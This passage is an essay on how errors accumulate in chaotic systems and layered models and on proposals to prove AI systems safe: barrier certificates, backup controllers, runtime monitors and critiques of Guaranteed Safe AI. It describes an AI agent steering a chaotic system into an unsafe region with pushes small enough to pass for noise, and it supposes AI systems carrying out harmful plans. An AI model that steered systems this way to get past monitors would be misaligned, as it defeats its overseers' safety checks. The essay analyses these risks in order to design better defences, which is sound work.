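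The usual defence is *shadowing*, which means that some other true run, from a slightly different start, stays close to the computed one. For the doubling map we can find it directly. Suppose the computed run is xₜ₊₁ = 2xₜ + wₜ, where each error wₜ is at most η. Then the point

yₜ = xₜ + wₜ/2 + wₜ₊₁/4 + wₜ₊₂/8 + …

doubles exactly at each step and is never more than η from xₜ. Errors that grow forwards in time shrink when traced backwards, so one small change to the start makes up for all of them.

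Similar guarantees hold for *uniformly hyperbolic* systems, in which every small difference grows or shrinks at a definite exponential rate everywhere. Most chaotic systems of practical interest aren't like this. Hammel and colleagues showed that many of their computed runs still stay close to a true run for a long time. In worse cases, errors in a given direction may first shrink and later grow, so they can't be corrected by working either forwards or backwards in time. According to *Statistics of shadowing time in nonhyperbolic chaotic systems with unstable dimension variability*, if the number of directions in which errors grow changes along a run, no true run of reasonable length stays near the computed one.

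Measurements can't always tell an engineer whether shadowing holds, because they only narrow a parameter to an interval. Coven, Kan and Yorke (1988), in *Pseudo-Orbit Shadowing in the Family of Tent Maps*, studied tent maps, rules whose graph rises in a straight line and then falls with the same steepness. Shadowing holds for almost every slope between √2 and 2, but every interval in that range, however narrow, contains slopes for which it fails. Coven and colleagues also prove that every computed run stays near a true run of a tent map with the same or a slightly larger slope, which limits the practical damage.

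A simulation can shadow a true run perfectly and still give the wrong statistics. A computer that stores 53 binary digits after the point can run the doubling map without any rounding error. Each step moves the digits left and fills the gap with a zero, so after at most 53 steps the state is 0 and stays there. This is a true run, but a very unusual one. Judging by this run, the system never visits the arc in the long run, whereas runs from almost every real starting point spend 1% of their time there.

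### Learned models with the wrong climate

Learned models can fail in the same way. In *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?*, Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy (2024) trained networks on 10,000 points from a run of the Lorenz system. One network predicted the rates of change with an average relative error below 5%, but its long runs followed a very different pattern from the real attractor.

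They then trained networks to match the *Jacobian* as well, which is the table of how strongly each variable's next value depends on each present value. This greatly improved the long-run statistics:

| Network type | Distance from true distribution, ordinary training | Distance with Jacobian training | Error in exponents, ordinary training | Error with Jacobian training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 18.97 | 0.68 | 9.70 | 0.012 |
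| Residual | 1.36 | 0.14 | 10.85 | 0.011 |
| Fourier neural operator | 10.54 | 1.31 | 22.16 | 0.051 |

The distance here is the *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. The exponents are the system's three Lyapunov exponents. Ordinary training got the largest one, about 0.9, roughly right. The error was mostly in the negative one, about −14.5, which describes how fast runs return to the attractor. A developer who checked only the prediction horizon could therefore miss the problem.

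Jacobian training also helped on a discretised equation with 127 variables. The best network trained this way matched more than half of the 64 largest exponents to within 10%, whereas the best one trained without it matched two. But for large systems, estimating the Jacobian from data can take a lot of computation.

Park and colleagues explain these results through shadowing. They assume that the true system is uniformly hyperbolic and that the network's rule and Jacobian stay accurate along the network's own runs. Under these assumptions, some true run stays near each network run. If that true run is also typical, the network's long-run statistics are approximately right. Typicality is a property of the real system, and training can't ensure it. On a variant called the plucked tent map, the network learned both the rule and its slopes well but still produced the wrong statistics.

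Even the good results are too weak for a promise about rare events. With a Wasserstein distance of 0.14, up to 14% of the probability can lie one unit away from where the model puts it. The model could therefore assign zero probability to an unsafe region where the real system spends several percent of its time. These distances also come from sample runs, so they are not proved bounds.

### Summaries that survive chaos, and agents that steer

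Some AI alignment researchers are more hopeful about chaos and argue that it is why short descriptions of large systems work at all. In their example of balls bouncing without friction on a billiard table, tiny errors soon make the balls' positions unpredictable, as in Heninger's pinball, but collisions don't magnify an error in the total energy. Someone forecasting the distant future needs only the energy, the number of balls and the size of the table, much as someone describing a gas needs only its temperature, volume and quantity. If most systems behave this way, the few quantities that stay predictable despite chaos are natural choices for the upper levels of a stack.

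The argument doesn't establish how few numbers remain, which its proponents treat as an empirical question. Living things complicate it because they preserve details. Genes survive for millions of years because cells copy and repair them, and people lock their doors to keep their belongings where they left them. The proponents answer that genes are themselves a good summary, since a description needn't cover the entire system. But a forecast for a city might then need a large amount of data, including the contents of every hard drive in it.

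For a safety proof, an agent that acts on the system is a bigger problem than one that stores information. The 1% figure for the doubling map assumes that the tiny shifts are random. An agent that can measure the state finely enough and choose the shifts can hold the system near the cycle 22/31, 13/31, 26/31, 21/31, 11/31. Since 22/31 is about 0.7097, the system then enters the unsafe arc every fifth step, or 20% of the time. The agent never needs to push by more than half a millionth, so an observer might easily mistake its pushes for noise. A verifier who relies on long-run statistics therefore has to model the actions of the AI and of any person who can respond to the state.

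Promises about conserved quantities are more reliable. A tiny push can add only a little energy to the billiard balls, and collisions don't increase that energy. But many well-timed pushes can add a lot, so engineers can promise an energy limit only for a limited number of pushes. Similarly, a battery can't release more heat than the energy stored in it and supplied to it, whoever controls the current. If that amount is too small to heat a neighbouring cell to its temperature limit, engineers can rule out a chain reaction without knowing the probability of a short circuit.

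An agent can also use chaos for safety. If it instead holds the doubling map near the cycle 1/3, 2/3, the state never enters the arc, and the pushes are just as small. The engineers can then replace a 1% risk at every step with a promise that always holds, provided the agent's measurements arrive on time and are finer than the pushes it has to choose.

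## Stopping error from accumulating

An agent that holds the doubling map near a safe cycle removes each error while it is still tiny. Several engineering methods do something similar, and their bounds grow little or not at all with the number of steps or levels. Each method depends on a condition that some systems can't meet.

### Restoring signals to legal values

MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Digital Abstraction* (2017) describes a machine that processes a black-and-white picture as a voltage, with 0 volts for black, 1 volt for white and values in between for greys. Each of its blocks copies or inverts the voltage. Every block is slightly inaccurate, so a long chain of them blurs the picture. No later block can correct the error, because a slightly wrong voltage is also the right voltage for a slightly different grey.

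Digital circuits avoid this by giving up the greys. They use only two values, and every component has to produce cleaner signals than it accepts. The MIT course works out these limits for one inverter, a component that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0:

| | Stands for 0 | Stands for 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | At most 0.5 V | At least 3.5 V |
| Input | At most 1 V | At least 3 V |

The 0.5 V gaps between the output and input limits are called *noise margins*. If noise raises an output from 0.5 to 0.9 V, the next inverter still reads it as 0 and produces at least 3.5 V. The error goes no further, so the chain can be any length.

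An inverter can do this only if it amplifies signals in the middle of its range. As the input rises from 1 to 3 V, the output has to fall from at least 3.5 V to at most 0.5 V, so somewhere it changes at least 1.5 times as fast as the input. Noise that pushes a signal into this region may therefore grow instead of disappearing.

### Von Neumann's threshold

Components can also fail outright. In lectures published in 1956, von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, assumed that each component gives the wrong output with probability ε, independently of the others. Suppose a component stores one bit by feeding its output back into itself. After s cycles, the bit is still correct with probability

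½ + ½(1 − 2ε)ˢ.

With ε = 0.5%, this is 68% after 100 cycles and 50.3% after 500, which is hardly better than a coin toss. Gács (1986) concludes that information stored anywhere in such a computer decays and must be actively maintained.

Von Neumann's remedy was to make three copies of each signal and take a majority vote. If each copy is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, at least two are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. The voting component can fail too, so its output is wrong with probability

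η′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

Suppose the signals start with a 10% chance of error, and three separate copies feed every vote:

| Votes in a row | Error if ε = 1% | Error if ε = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 3.7% | 21.7% |
| 2 | 1.4% | 27.2% |
| 3 | 1.06% | 30.9% |
| Limit | 1.03% | 50% |

The threshold between the two outcomes is ε = 1/6. When η is small, a vote multiplies a change in η by only about 6η, so errors shrink. When η is near one half, the factor is 1.5(1 − 2ε), which exceeds one only if ε is below 1/6. The votes, like the inverter, have to amplify changes in the middle of the range to correct errors at the two ends. Otherwise every signal drifts towards 50% and loses its information.

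A useful circuit also has to combine different signals, and in those steps the errors add instead of cancelling. Von Neumann's first complete construction therefore needed ε below 0.73%, and his second needed it below 1.07%. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (Tan, Ho and Chuang, 2023) lists later results that raise these limits to 1/6 for components with three inputs and (3 − √7)/4, or about 8.9%, for components with two. These limits apply to circuits in which each output feeds only one other component. *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates* (2007) proves that such circuits with two-input components cannot reliably compute every function once ε reaches the limit.

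The first construction was also far too expensive, because it tripled the circuit at every step. A calculation 160 steps deep would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ components, which von Neumann put slightly above the number of electrons in the universe. His second construction sends each signal along a bundle of many lines. If at least 93% of the lines are on, the bundle stands for 1, and if at most 7% are on, it stands for 0. After each operation, further components push the bundle back towards all on or all off. With ε = 0.5%, the chance that one operation on a bundle fails is roughly:

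| Lines in the bundle | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3% |
| 5,000 | 6 in a million |
| 10,000 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 20,000 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

Von Neumann considered a machine with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each operating every 5 microseconds. Using his formula, a later editor recalculated that 14,000 lines per bundle would limit the machine to about one error in eight hours, and that 25% more lines would make it 1,600 times as reliable. Tan and colleagues write that the overhead grows only with the logarithm of the circuit's size.

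This is why computing can have so many trustworthy levels. Hardware produces bits that are almost always exactly right, which makes exact refinement possible for compilers and operating systems.

Von Neumann's method depends on errors being independent. He scrambled the lines between operations because related errors could otherwise build up and keep recurring. He also called a constant, independent error probability ε unrealistic. Voting cannot correct an error shared by every copy of a model, such as a wrong heat capacity in a battery model.

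Temperature also has no fixed set of legal values to restore. A pack can be at 40.3 °C as well as at 40 °C, and rounding the model's temperature to the nearest ten degrees would discard information the engineers need. Von Neumann noted that restoring every signal to the same level destroys information, because a system with a single stable state has no memory. In a battery this can be an advantage, because if the pack always returns to the same temperature, the effects of earlier errors die out.

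### Feedback that brings runs together

A system is *incrementally stable* if any two of its runs that receive the same inputs approach each other, whatever their starting states. The cooler battery pack, with a growth factor of 0.9, is an example. In *Approximately bisimilar symbolic models for nonlinear control systems*, Pola, Girard and Tabuada (2008) proved that every incrementally stable system can be approximated by a simplified model to any chosen accuracy, over runs of any length. If the system stays in a bounded region, the simplified model has finitely many states.

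For the battery, the simplified model can round the temperature to a grid of fixed values. Suppose the original model and the grid model are at most ε apart. A minute later the physics has reduced the gap to at most 0.9ε, and rounding adds at most r. The gap never exceeds ε if

0.9ε + r ≤ ε,

which means that r is at most a tenth of ε. To stay within 1 °C, the engineers can allow a rounding error of 0.1 °C and place the grid points 0.2 °C apart. A grid from 0 to 60 °C then has 301 points.

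Each model can match the other's temperature to within 1 °C, so even a failed search for a controller on the grid model gives us a result about the original. If no controller can keep the grid model below 50 °C, none can keep the original model below 49 °C.

With a growth factor of 1.1, no rounding error r is small enough to keep the gap within ε, because 1.1ε + r is always more than ε. *Symbolic Models for Nonlinear Control Systems Without Stability Assumptions* (Zamani, Pola and colleagues, 2012) showed how to build a finite model of a bounded region despite this growth, by giving each grid point several possible successors, enough to cover the widening gap. A controller that works for every possible successor also works on the original system, because it measures the state at every step and finds a nearby grid point again.

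However, a failed search no longer proves that no controller exists, because the grid may be too coarse. The controller also needs its measurements. Without them, an initial rounding error of 0.1 °C exceeds the 5 °C margin after 42 minutes when the growth factor is 1.1.

Feedback can sometimes stabilize a system that is unstable on its own. If the fan removes an extra 0.3 °C a minute for every degree the pack is too hot, the growth factor falls from 1.1 to 0.8. This works only while the fan has spare power and reacts quickly enough.

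### Holding a chaotic system near one orbit

Feedback can work on chaotic systems too. A chaotic attractor typically contains infinitely many orbits that repeat exactly, but all are unstable, so the slightest error carries the system away from them. In *Controlling Chaos*, Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990) showed that small, well-timed changes to one of the system's parameters can hold it near such an orbit. The corrections begin once the state happens to come close to the chosen orbit, and recur on each pass.

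We can work out what this takes for the doubling map near the cycle 1/3, 2/3. Let d be the distance from the cycle. Each step doubles d, noise changes it by at most w, and the controller adds a push. The controller's measurement of d is wrong by at most m. If it pushes back by twice the measured distance, the distance that remains is at most

2m + w.

The next push therefore never needs to be larger than 6m + 2w. If m and w are both one millionth, pushes of at most 8 millionths keep the state within 3 millionths of the cycle forever.

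Late measurements make this much harder. If readings arrive ten steps late, the measurement error has doubled ten times, and the noise added since then has grown as well. The controller can then estimate the state only to within about 0.002, and the pushes have to be about 1,500 times as large. Readings 20 steps late give no useful information about the present state.

The controller also has to wait for the state to come close to the orbit. With pushes of 8 millionths, it would typically wait on the order of 100,000 steps, and the uncontrolled state would spend about 1% of them in the unsafe arc. Ott and colleagues also discussed how noise can occasionally throw the state out of the controlled region, after which the wait begins again. A safety proof requires the system to start near the orbit and the noise to have a firm limit.

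### Proving that nothing crosses a boundary

Engineers often don't need the system to follow any particular path, as long as it stays on the right side of a boundary. Let x be the number of degrees by which the battery pack is hotter than the surrounding air, and suppose the pack is unsafe above x = 30. In a hot pack, each minute multiplies x by 1.1, and the controller can remove u degrees, after allowing for the heat from charging. The model is

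x → 1.1x − u,

with an error of at most 0.17 °C per minute.

If x is at most 30 now, the controller can choose u to be at least 1.1x − 29.83. The model then predicts at most 29.83, so the real x stays at or below 30. The same argument applies every minute after that. When x is 30, the fan has to remove at least 3.17 °C a minute.

In this pack, the error bound for a predicted path reaches 516 °C after an hour. The boundary still holds because the argument for each minute relies only on x being at most 30, not on any earlier prediction, so the model's error counts once per step and never accumulates.

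The function x − 30 is a simple *barrier certificate*. A barrier certificate is a function of the state that is at most zero at every permitted starting state, is positive at every unsafe state, and never goes from at most zero to positive as the system runs. The states where it is at most zero form an *invariant*, a set that the system never leaves. Prajna and Jadbabaie introduced the method in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (2004).

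The boundary that the engineers want may not be one that they can hold. Suppose the fan can remove at most 3 °C a minute. It can hold a boundary at c only if

1.1c − 3 + 0.17 ≤ c,

which means that c is at most 28.3. A pack at x = 29 is still safe, but the fan may no longer be able to stop it from heating up. The controller therefore has to act at 28.3 instead of 30.

A barrier can also tame the Lorenz system, whose path is so hard to predict. Half the squared distance from the point (0, 0, 38) changes at the rate

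−10x² − y² − (8/3)(z − 19)² + 962.7.

On a sphere of radius 40 around that point, this is never above −59.7, so the distance shrinks at a rate of at least 1.49 per time unit. No run that starts inside the sphere can leave it, even if the equations' rates are wrong by up to 1.4 per time unit. An error that large would typically spoil a prediction of the path in about half a time unit.

However, z can reach 78 within the sphere, while in typical runs it stays below 50. If the unsafe region began at z = 60, the engineers would need a barrier that fits the attractor more closely. They can search for one among polynomials by computer, or train a neural network and check it with a solver, but failing to find a barrier doesn't prove the system unsafe.

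### Bounding the chance of a crossing

When a disturbance has no firm limit that a controller could absorb, engineers can look for a *supermartingale*, a quantity whose expected value never rises from one step to the next. If such a quantity V is never negative and is at least 1 at every unsafe state, the chance of *ever* reaching an unsafe state is at most V's starting value. This is because V's expected value stays at or below its starting value even if each run is stopped when it first becomes unsafe. That expected value is at least the probability that a run has become unsafe, since V is at least 1 in those runs and never negative in the others.

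Suppose the pack is k degrees below its limit. Each minute it warms by one degree with probability 1/4, and otherwise cools by one degree. Let V be 3^(−k). Its expected value a minute later is

¼ · 3^(−(k−1)) + ¾ · 3^(−(k+1)) = 3^(−k),

so it doesn't rise. A pack that starts 5 degrees below the limit therefore has at most a 1 in 243 chance of ever reaching it, or about 0.4%. If the engineers know only that the chance of warming is at most 0.3, they can use (3/7)^k instead, which gives 1.4%.

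A real pack can't keep cooling forever. Suppose it stops at air temperature, 20 degrees below the limit, where it warms with probability 1/4 and otherwise stays at that temperature. The expected value of V then rises there by about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰. The engineers have to add this amount to the bound for every minute of use, which adds 0.075% over ten years and brings the total to just under 0.5%. The pack would certainly reach its limit if it ran forever, but the bound is still useful over the life of a battery.

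The bound also requires that the chance of warming stay within its limit regardless of what happened before, and an AI that chooses its currents based on the temperature could violate that requirement.

### Renewing a short promise

An AI controller may be too complicated for anyone to find a barrier that holds for everything it does. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a design for this case, called *black-box simplex*, which combines an advanced controller with a simpler, more conservative backup. Shortly before each action, the verifier checks that the backup could still recover afterwards, so it doesn't have to prove that the advanced controller will always be safe.

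For the battery, the backup stops charging and runs the fan at its full 3 °C a minute. It can recover from any state with x at most 28.3. Suppose the AI asks for a current that would heat the pack by 2 °C in the next minute, on top of the pack's own growth. At x = 23, the highest possible result is

1.1 × 23 + 2 + 0.17 = 27.47,

so the check allows it. At x = 24 the result could be 28.57, so the backup takes over.

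The proof is by induction. The pack starts in a recoverable state. If the AI's action passes the check, the next state is also recoverable. If the action fails, the backup acts instead, and it always takes the pack from one recoverable state to another. The pack is therefore recoverable at every step, however the AI chooses its actions.

Only the error over the short time the check covers matters. If the check takes a minute to run, it has to look two minutes ahead, and the error bound rises from 0.17 to 0.36 °C. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a check over at least two steps for this kind of switch. Dalrymple and colleagues propose something similar on a longer time scale: people deploy an AI for a fixed period, and it shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless a verifier approves it again. A shorter period makes each proof easier but leaves less time to produce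 the next one.

The remaining difficulty is in designing the backup, which must be able to reach a safe state and stay there. A charger can simply stop, but an aircraft's backup has to be able to reach a runway. The proof that the backup is safe has to allow for the model's errors. The AI must also be unable to disable the backup, and no single fault should both make the AI misbehave and stop the fan. The set of states the backup can recover from has to be large enough to let the AI do useful work.

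At each step, the backup can produce a specific plan for reaching safety and have the verifier check it, so it doesn't need a proof that covers every state in advance. The system stores the latest plan that passed and follows it if the next check fails.

### Comparing the model with the data

The barrier and the backup both rely on the model being wrong by at most 0.17 °C a minute. A *runtime monitor* checks this during use by comparing each prediction with the thermometer reading a minute later. If the difference is larger than a model error of 0.17 °C and the thermometer's error could together explain, the monitor switches control to the backup.

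A monitor can be useful even when nobody has proved an error bound. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which learned in a simulation that models the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs. This simplification has no certified error bound, but a monitor could detect when the real ball moves differently from the simulation's prediction.

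The monitor only reacts after the model has gone wrong, though, and the backup's proof relies on the same model. Suppose a fault increases the error from 0.17 to 2 °C a minute. The fan can then hold a boundary only up to

(3 − 2)/0.1 = 10

degrees above the air, instead of 28.3. If the pack is at 25 when the monitor raises the alarm, switching to the backup may be too late. To guarantee recovery from such a fault, the engineers have to include it in the backup's proof from the start and keep the pack much cooler.

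*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) builds a monitor of this kind into a *safety filter*, a program that overrides a robot's action when it might lead to failure. The filter uses a learned world model to predict the next compressed state and a learned score to rate how safe each state is. After every step, it measures how far the predicted state was from the one inferred from the cameras. Recent errors set the radius of a ball around the next prediction, and the filter searches that ball for the state with the worst safety score. If this score is too low, a safety controller takes over. The filter therefore becomes more cautious as the model becomes less accurate.

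In one simulation, a car entered a slippery area where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. Two existing filters failed to prevent a collision. The first compared several networks' predictions, but they all made the same wrong prediction. The second checked whether the safety scores were consistent with one another, and they were, because they all came from the same wrong model. Cao and Bansal's filter detected the jump in prediction error and steered the car away in time.

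They also made 480 runs with a real robot arm that had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The runs replayed recorded throws, half of which had originally failed. Under normal conditions, all four filters rescued many of the failed throws. When the arm jerked the tomato out forcefully, Cao and Bansal's filter and the one that compares networks still rescued many, while the other two mostly failed. When the camera images arrived ten steps late, the best of the other three filters rescued half as many throws as Cao and Bansal's.

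The results were more mixed in a simulated task where an arm had to move a globe without knocking over a vase. With timing errors added, the new filter completed the most tasks. The filter that compares networks had fewer failures, but it often stalled the robot before the task was finished.

Cao and Bansal prove a theorem about how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, and its numbers show how far this is from a safety guarantee. With the settings used on the real arm, the theorem gives at least a 75% probability that the error exceeds the radius in no more than

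45% + 17/T

of the steps, where T is the number of steps and 17/T is a fraction. In a run of 100 steps, that allows the error to exceed the radius 62% of the time, and the misses may all come at the most dangerous moments. The theorem also assumes that new runs resemble those used for calibration, which may not hold once the filter starts intervening. Even when the radius is large enough, the learned safety score may be wrong. Cao and Bansal say plainly that their method is reactive and "does not provide formal safety guarantees".

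Some hazards would not show up as a prediction error until too late. In *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) discuss a car turning across traffic when an obstacle may be hiding a pedestrian. If the model cannot represent the hidden pedestrian, better calibration of its probabilities can't correct that omission. Ma and colleagues conclude that runtime safety claims still depend on assumptions about the model, the measurements and the operating conditions. A monitor can test those assumptions only where it has data.

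### Surroundings that nobody can steer

The battery's boundary of 28.3 comes from a general rule. If a system multiplies deviations by a factor a above one, the controller can correct by at most p per step, and the model is wrong by at most e, the largest deviation from which the controller can guarantee recovery is

(p − e)/(a − 1).

If p is no larger than e, nothing can be guaranteed. For most of the world around an AI system, p is close to zero. An airline can measure a storm well but can't push it back. A controller could respond to a metal filament inside a battery cell, but the thermometer doesn't detect the filament until the short circuit has begun.

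A system can sometimes stay safe without controlling its surroundings. An aircraft doesn't have to steer a storm if it always keeps enough fuel to reach an airport that the storm couldn't have reached by the time the aircraft lands. This works because the specification concerns the aircraft, which has a safe place to go. If the specification concerns the surroundings, such as whether a river floods a town or a disease spreads through a city, there may be no backup that can restore safety once something goes wrong. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes the approach as best suited to domains that scientists understand well and that chaos doesn't dominate, and less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do.

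## Judging the proposals for AI proved safe on multi-scale models

People who want to prove AI systems safe usually write about systems larger than a battery pack, such as electricity grids, supply chains and machines that make DNA. The most ambitious of them hope to describe such systems by stacking models all the way up from physics.

### The ladder of world models

Dalrymple and colleagues arrange world models on a ladder, according to how much safety each kind would provide if someone managed to build it:

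| Level | World model | What ties it to the real world |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data and the code | Nothing that anyone can check |
| 1 | A trained simulator that works as a black box | Its error on test data |
| 2 | A learned model that generates possible cause-and-effect models | Tests of whether it gives enough credence to models that people wrote, such as those in scientific papers |
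| 3 | One or more cause-and-effect models, perhaps written with the help of machine learning | A full audit by human experts |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of the laws of physics | Proof |
| 5 | None; the specification has to hold in every possible world | No tie necessary |

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest Level 5 for sensors and something weaker for social behaviour within the same system. A sensor is a physical device, though, so at most its digital part could meet the Level 5 standard. They also put models that engineers write by hand, such as those for aircraft controllers, on Level 4 or 5. That seems too high, because engineers usually take an aircraft's lift and drag from wind tunnels and flight tests rather than deriving them from the behaviour of particles. Most such models belong on Level 3 by the definitions in the table.

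At Level 4, a proof has to cover every level between the laws of physics and the quantity in the specification. To make this manageable, Dalrymple and colleagues propose combining approximate models as modules. For details they cite *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who write that physical, digital and social systems "can be precisely modeled as formal systems". Approximate modules need an error budget, which precise models would not, and Dalrymple and colleagues don't include one in their discussion of world models. Their definition of a sound abstraction keeps a chain of levels sound, but it doesn't limit how wide the range of answers at the top level can become.

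Suppose the battery's stack went down to electrons and had six levels, each multiplying incoming errors by 3. If the engineers gave every level an equal share of the 0.17 °C they allow per minute, the bottom level's error would grow by a factor of 3⁵ = 243 on its way up, so it would have to stay below the equivalent of about 0.0001 °C. An error budget would contain a bound like this for every module, and somebody would have to prove each one.

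### What the critics doubt

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) expects formal verification to provide, at best, guarantees about rough approximations of the world over short periods. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to search its onboard design exhaustively for errors, but nobody proved anything about the landing itself. According to an analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails, so even a perfect proof of the software would leave about 80% of the risk.

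Dickson adds that a proof about the world needs data about its present state as well as rules for how it changes. He thinks both are far out of reach for biology. In 2022, researchers simulated a deliberately simple cell of two billion atoms for 20 minutes of its life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and simulating them all for a year would take about 10¹⁸ times as much computation, even if each were as simple as that one.

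Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that adding a world model only moves the problem, because the developer then has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather people ask directly what could go wrong and why.

He is right that the problem moves, but it can become easier when it does. Whether a battery pack will ever overheat is a question about years of use. The barrier certificate for the battery replaced it with whether the model can be wrong by more than 0.17 °C in one minute, which engineers can test on a bench. This exchange is much less attractive for a Level 4 stack, because one question about safety becomes a separate question about accuracy for every link.

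### Deriving a level or overbuilding it

Another critic in the debate over Dickson's essay doubts that anyone could build Level 4 even for ordinary machines. The critic argues that engineers rarely derive one level from the level below. They use different approximations for optical fibres, friction and semiconductors, take many of their numbers from measurements at the higher level, and overbuild the machine to damp whatever they can't model.

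A defender who has worked in molecular dynamics replies that physicists know how quantum theory simplifies to chemistry, and chemistry to the mechanics of solids and fluids, and that they know what each step leaves out. For decades, for example, density functional theory was almost the only computationally practical way to calculate a semiconductor's band gap (the energy an electron needs before it can conduct) from first principles. Its answers were always too small. Everyone in the field knew this, and researchers didn't accept special corrections that would have hidden the error.

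This is good evidence that researchers do these calculations honestly, but it also supports the critic's argument. Researchers knew about the error because they had measured real band gaps. To use density functional theory in a sound chain of models, they would need a proved upper limit on its error for materials nobody has measured yet.

Overbuilding, on the other hand, is better news for safety proofs than the critic suggests. A fan that removes 3 °C a minute can hold the battery at 28.3 degrees above the air only if the model is wrong by at most 0.17 °C a minute. With a fan twice as strong, the model could be wrong by

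6 − 0.1 × 28.3 = 3.17 °C

a minute, nearly 19 times as much. Tests on whole packs might support an error limit that loose without any chemistry model at all. The result would be a Level 3 guarantee, since the limit would rest on measurement and expert judgement. This option exists only for things that engineers design, though. Nobody can overbuild an immune system or a river.

### Putting the model's uncertainty into the proof

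Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that chaos may make an accurate world model impossible, and give three answers. The first is that a world model should include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee is weaker when the model is less reliable. They illustrate this with the (1 − ε)ⁿ formula from the discussion of failure probabilities, where ε is the highest chance per step that the model is wrong and n is the number of steps.

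With one step per minute, this gives the following guarantees:

| Chance per minute that the model is wrong | 10,000 minutes (a week) | 1,000,000 minutes (nearly two years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | Practically 0 |
| 1 in a million | 99% | 37% |
| 1 in a billion | 99.999% | 99.9% |

A model that is right in 9,999 minutes out of 10,000 guarantees almost nothing over a week. To promise a 99.9% chance of no failure over a million steps, the developers need a failure chance of about one in a billion per step. Showing this by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would take about three billion independent minutes without a failure, or about 5,700 packs running for a year.

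Some proposed specifications are stricter still. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the first plan for a British research programme, gives an example in which the AI must have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming anyone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. Even if the proof left no other risk, meeting that limit over a million steps would require the model's own chance of failure to be below one in ten billion per step.

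So the first answer is correct, but it doesn't rescue a long guarantee. It tells the developers honestly how weak the guarantee has become.

The formula does treat every wrong step as a disaster, and a good design can avoid that. Suppose that in one minute out of 10,000 the battery model is wrong by up to 1 °C instead of 0.17 °C. The engineers keep the pack at or below 27 degrees above the air instead of 28.3. A single bad minute can then take it to at most 27.83, from which the fan at full power brings it back below 27 within 11 minutes. Only a second bad minute during those 11 can cause trouble. The chance of this happening at any time in a week is at most

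10,000 × 0.0001 × 11 × 0.0001 = 0.11%.

The guarantee for the week rises from 37% to 99.89%, with the same model. Over a million minutes it is still 89%.

This calculation depends on two conditions that the formula did not require. Someone has to prove that even a bad minute adds no more than 1 °C of error. The chance of a bad minute also has to stay at 1 in 10,000 when the previous minute was bad, which won't be true if a failing thermometer or a heatwave caused the error.

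### Whether a dangerous AI implies a predictable world

The second answer is cleverer. In many of the most worrying scenarios, an AI carries out a complicated plan very reliably. Dalrymple and colleagues reason that if an AI can do this, the world must be predictable enough for people to model it accurately.

But an agent that corrects its course doesn't need long-range prediction. The agent that steered the doubling map into the unsafe arc every fifth step only had to measure the state and choose the next tiny push. Without those pushes, a starting error of one part in a million would have ruined any forecast after 20 steps.

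The argument still has some merit. If an agent reliably reaches its goal, that outcome is predictable, and a verifier could in principle use this fact. But the verifier also has to bound side effects that nobody is steering, and has to do so before the AI acts, whereas the agent can wait and see what happens.

A verifier also needs a more accurate model than an AI planning harm does. A plan that works one time in ten already makes the AI dangerous, and a model that is right most of the time may be enough for that. To promise 99.9% safety, the verifier needs a much better model, in a form people can check. The AI's success would not show that such a model exists. The argument also leaves out accidents, which require no plan.

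### Whether every strategy needs the same assumptions

Dalrymple and colleagues' third answer is that any strategy for safe AI relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and a world model at least makes them explicit. They add that if nobody can model the world well enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, presumably nobody can ensure it by other means.

The first part is hard to dispute. Explicit assumptions are a real advantage, since an engineer can test a stated heat capacity but not one hidden in a network's weights. But strategies differ in how much they assume. A fuse that cuts the charging current at a set temperature depends on the fuse working and on the pack being unable to heat itself further once the current stops. A proof from chemistry up to the pack depends on every level's own error and amplification factor.

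The claim that no other means exist is true only if "well enough" means well enough for the specification in question. The sphere around the Lorenz attractor needed hardly any accuracy and only a few lines of calculation. The argument supports searching for the crudest model that still proves the specification, but it gives no reason to think that this model will be built on a stack of models reaching down to physics.

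### Accuracy without exactness

Nora Ammann, who later took over the British programme, answers several critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She responds to Dickson's point about initial conditions by arguing that a bound has to be accurate but not exact. For example, a model may specify only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees, which can be true and useful even if nobody knows the temperature of each part.

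The Lorenz sphere supports this, as do conserved quantities such as energy. Whether the bound is *useful* is a separate matter, and here a comment under the essay is scathing. Its author calls it "risible" to claim that sound over-approximations can be feasible without being vacuous. (The comment is probably by Hatfield-Dodds, as a later commenter responds that "in broad strokes I agree with Zac".)

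The comment is too strong as a general statement. Tran and colleagues proved useful bounds for linear systems with around a thousand variables, and Mathiesen and colleagues certified a network for a seven-variable spacecraft model. But these are closed systems with known equations, and the comment's author accepts that the method suits well-understood closed domains. The author objects that advocates cite such domains to argue that the method is feasible, but cite the dangers of general AI to argue that it is important.

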